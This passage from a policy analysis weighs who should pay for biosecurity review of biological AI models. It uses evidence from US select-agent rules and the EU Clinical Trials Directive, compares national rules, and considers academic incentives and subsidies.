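Under the earlier assumptions, triage and a computer-based review take 88 hours of a researcher's time, worth $6,600, even if the review itself is free. A laboratory that also paid the reviewers would spend $83,600 in total. Having someone else pay the fee therefore cuts the laboratory's cost by about 92% but does not shorten the delay.

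### US research on dangerous pathogens

No study has measured whether the cost of review changes where or whether biological AI models are built, so the evidence has to come from laboratory and hospital research. In 2001 and 2002 Congress tightened the rules on "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could serve as weapons. Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared publications on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the new laws. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports their finding that select-agent research came to cost two to five times as much per paper. Casman told Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that $1 million of anthrax funding produced an average of 17 papers before 2002 and 3 afterwards.

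These figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. According to Grant, funding had soared and the number of papers had also risen. If anthrax papers rose while papers per dollar fell more than fivefold, funding must have grown more than fivefold. Almost any field that received that much more money would produce fewer papers per dollar, because much of the money would go to buildings, equipment and training. But the rules did have some effect. Researchers told Casman that money was going to guards, cameras and walls, and some said the paperwork had doubled the time their work took.

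The study did not find that American scientists left the field in large numbers. But American authors collaborated less with foreign ones, and more authors entered and left the field than before. The team didn't see this change among researchers studying an unregulated bacterium. If review rules for biological models had a similar effect, international projects would suffer more than domestic ones.

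Who paid for compliance seems to have mattered a lot. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, interviewed people at universities, public health laboratories and companies. Many academic institutions had given up select-agent work, and the cost of security was a major reason. Universities had no federal grants for maintaining their security systems, and maintenance cost about as much over time as buying the systems. Contract research companies passed the expense on to their clients. Those clients were mostly developing drugs and vaccines under government contracts, so the government ended up paying and industry bore very little of the cost.

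Berger and colleagues interviewed a limited number of people and couldn't say how common each problem was. Their account is also hard to reconcile with the earlier study, which found no exodus. New laboratories, attracted by the extra money, may have replaced the ones that quit, which would fit the higher turnover of authors. The interviews also cover a further tightening of the rules in 2012, after the earlier study.

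Some researchers responded to slow reviews by switching to unregulated topics, according to the same interviews. A biologist who has studied one pathogen for years may have to build new expertise to switch topics. A machine-learning group can probably switch from viral proteins to enzymes in weeks, so I expect delays to redirect model developers more easily than biologists.

### Academic drug trials in Europe

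The European Union's Clinical Trials Directive is a better test of who should pay, because countries applied the same law with different amounts of help. From 2004, it held academic researchers to the same monitoring and documentation standards as drug companies. *Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive* (Hartmann, 2012) compared the average number of trial applications per year in six countries over the three years before and after each put the directive into effect.

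| Country | Academic and other non-commercial trials | Change | Change in commercial trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | 592 to 256 | −57% | −12% |
| France | 310 to 247 | −20% | −18% |
| Spain | 130 to 104 | −20% | +25% |
| Netherlands | 292 to 246 | −16% | −13% |
| Germany | 197 to 259 | +31% | −10% |
| Italy | 153 to 260 | +70% | +11% |

Among the non-commercial changes, only those in the UK, France and Italy were statistically significant. Germany's earlier figures seem to be estimates, and the UK's exclude the earliest phase of testing.

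Italy waived the fees that non-commercial researchers would have owed to ethics committees and the national drug agency. It also helped with the cost of the drugs under test and raised money for independent research through a 5% levy on drug companies' promotional budgets. Then in 2009 it set minimum insurance requirements for trials. Many institutions responded by limiting how many their staff could start, and non-commercial trials fell after eight years of growth. That reversal makes the Italian case more convincing, since the number of trials moved in both directions as the burden on researchers changed.

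Academic trials in Denmark did no worse than commercial ones after the directive, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *EU’s Clinical Trial Directive ‘put no brake on trials’* (2008). The Danish researchers credited units funded by universities and their hospitals, which helped academics meet the new standards for free. Academic research declined in Austria, which hadn't provided such units.

Other things were changing too. The UK's decline began around 2002, before the directive took effect, and its health service was introducing its own layers of research approval. Italy started with few trials for its population, so it had room to grow, and its levy paid for research as well as compliance. Applications grew by about 7% a year in the United States and by 30% or more in China and South Korea. Some European trials may have moved there, but Hartmann's figures can't show whether they did, and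 drug companies had other reasons to expand in Asia.

Estimates of the damage also vary widely. The EORTC, a European cancer research network, reported that its trial costs rose by 85% and its new trials fell by 63%, according to *Low-risk trials for children and pregnant women threatened by unnecessary strict regulations*. But *Activation of Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trials with a Pharmaceutical for Cancer Patients* notes that official German statistics don't really support the EU's claim of a 25% fall in trials overall.

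The German statistics suggest that researchers changed the kind of study they ran. Trials that compare ways of using existing treatments for childhood cancer fell from 33 in 2002 to 2 in 2017, while patient registries, which face fewer requirements, rose from 1 to 28. *Academic treatment optimization studies in oncology and internal medicine* attributes this change to the extra burden the directive placed on academics. Other causes may have contributed over those 15 years. Still, the change is a reason not to exempt fine-tuned models from triage, because laboratories could similarly switch to fine-tuning.

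There is less evidence that companies took over academic work. Commercial trials in the UK also fell, so most of the missing academic trials seem to have disappeared or changed form. Companies might be just as unwilling to adopt an academic model that had no obvious use in a product.

The UK's 57% fall would be a poor forecast for biological models in general, because the directive imposed substantial requirements on every trial, while about 95% of models would need only triage. It may be a more reasonable pessimistic case for flagged models. If nonprofits build 36 of the 40 flagged models and respond as British academics did, they would build about 20 fewer models a year. Applying the same percentage to all 720 nonprofit models would mean about 410 fewer, which is plausible only if every developer faced a large bill or a long wait.

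### How easily a model can move

Moving a model is much easier than moving a laboratory or a trial. Anthrax research needs a secure building, and a trial needs hospitals and patients. A small biological model needs rented processors and data, and the most common data sources, the Protein Data Bank and UniProt, are free to researchers almost everywhere. Moulange and colleagues warned in 2023 that developers scattered around the world could exploit differences between countries' rules.

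US export controls would do little to stop developers from moving their work abroad. The controls generally exempt published information and fundamental research, although Moulange and colleagues found it unclear how the rules applied to biological models. A university could probably share its code with a foreign partner by publishing it.

The people are harder to move, since a professor with students, grants and a job is unlikely to emigrate to avoid a $77,000 bill. Letting a foreign partner publish the model is easier, but the partner may want to lead the paper. A grant condition could cover work that the grantee passes to a partner, whereas a charge on domestic developers might miss it.

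Models that triage flags for review may be harder to move abroad than other models. Epoch AI thinks data limits progress in biological AI more than computing does, and scarce, sensitive data is a likely reason for triage to flag a model. A university that holds new measurements of how viral mutations affect transmission can keep them in the country or require review as a condition of sharing them. Those restrictions wouldn't work for a model trained on public influenza and coronavirus sequences, which researchers abroad can obtain just as easily.

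### Current rules in four places

With no country apparently requiring outside review yet, developers have little reason to move. Countries differ in how close their existing rules come.

**The United States** regulates laboratory work and DNA orders more than the model, as its July and November 2026 policies show. NIH is also rewriting its biosafety rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend them from recombinant and synthetic genetic material to all biohazards, while cutting requirements for low-risk research. Software isn't a biohazard in the ordinary sense, so a laboratory that only trains models would presumably see little change.

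**The European Union** has the most detailed law, but what it covers is the least certain. The AI Act exempts models that developers create and use solely for scientific research, and separately exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A model that a university publishes for anyone to use, including drug companies, may not fit either exemption. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) advises researchers to check whether they have built something the Act regulates and whether they count as its provider. It also says the line between an AI "system" and a "model" is legally uncertain.

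The Act's rules for general-purpose models could also reach some biological ones. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law for Now* argues that the large version of ESM3, a protein model, already meets the Commission's test because its training used enough computing power and protein sequences could count as a language. The article says the AI Office would only need to clarify this.

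Even then, ESM3 might not need a biological risk assessment. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that this duty applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", who have considerable discretion over how to evaluate the risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, about ten times the largest biological training run in Epoch AI's survey. The Commission can choose to designate smaller models.

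Britain is offering money and partnerships. The Cabinet Office says its new AI Biosecurity Lab will work with universities and companies, and the announcement includes no review requirement for either.

**China** is the hardest country to assess, and it matters because it is one of the two largest producers. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt research institutions that don't offer them. Separate measures from the same year require universities doing sensitive work in the life sciences or AI to set up ethics committees, but these provide only internal review. If the United States charged its laboratories and China didn't, American teams with Chinese partners could avoid the charge through them, though political restrictions on such partnerships might prevent this.

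### Academic rewards for open release

A university scientist's career depends partly on releasing models openly. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion and tenure committees writes that these committees reward publications, open code and open weights. It took years to persuade them to value software at all, and most still wouldn't recognise a controlled-access model as a comparable contribution. The developer would also have to keep paying to host such a model.

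An unfavorable safety review can hurt a junior researcher even when someone else pays the reviewer. A researcher who has to restrict a model loses some of the credit for it and has to run a service to give others access. Some would choose a different project to avoid the risk, and others might publish the weights before asking for a review. Paying the evaluator doesn't address either problem. It would help, at almost no cost, if university committees gave a reviewed, controlled-access model as much credit as an open one, although each university would have to agree to this separately.

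The speed of review matters for similar reasons. Berger and colleagues heard that delays under the select-agent rules could hold back researchers' publications, grants and promotions. A postdoc with a year left on a contract might find a free six-month review more discouraging than a $2,000 triage fee that the laboratory could pay.

### Free review as an attraction

Review could even attract developers if it came with something they wanted. Italy's growth suggests this, but its levy also provided new research money, so it is hard to separate the effect of that money from the effect of free approval.

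If a government gave every flagged laboratory a free review and $20,000 of computing, a laboratory with a $5,000 training bill and $6,600 in staff costs would come out $8,400 ahead. Across 40 models, the computing would cost $800,000, or about 6% of the estimated $12.6 million annual bill. Some foreign teams might then submit their models, which would let reviewers examine work they couldn't otherwise reach.

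However, laboratories would gain from being flagged. A developer with a harmless model might overstate its risk at triage to get the computing, and each false alarm would cost the government another $75,000. Giving a $600 credit to every laboratory that completed triage, flagged or not, would avoid this. The credit would cover the eight hours triage took and cost $480,000 across 800 models.

Hosting is a better benefit to offer with the full review, because it is most useful to a laboratory whose model shouldn't be open. Half an engineer's time for each of the 40 flagged models would cost $3 million in the first year, and the total would grow as models accumulated. A shared platform should be much cheaper per model, and it would spare the laboratory the upkeep that worries the Virginia academic. But a laboratory that expects its model to pass doesn't need hosting, and one that intends to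 publish regardless won't want it, so the offer would mainly attract developers already willing to restrict access.
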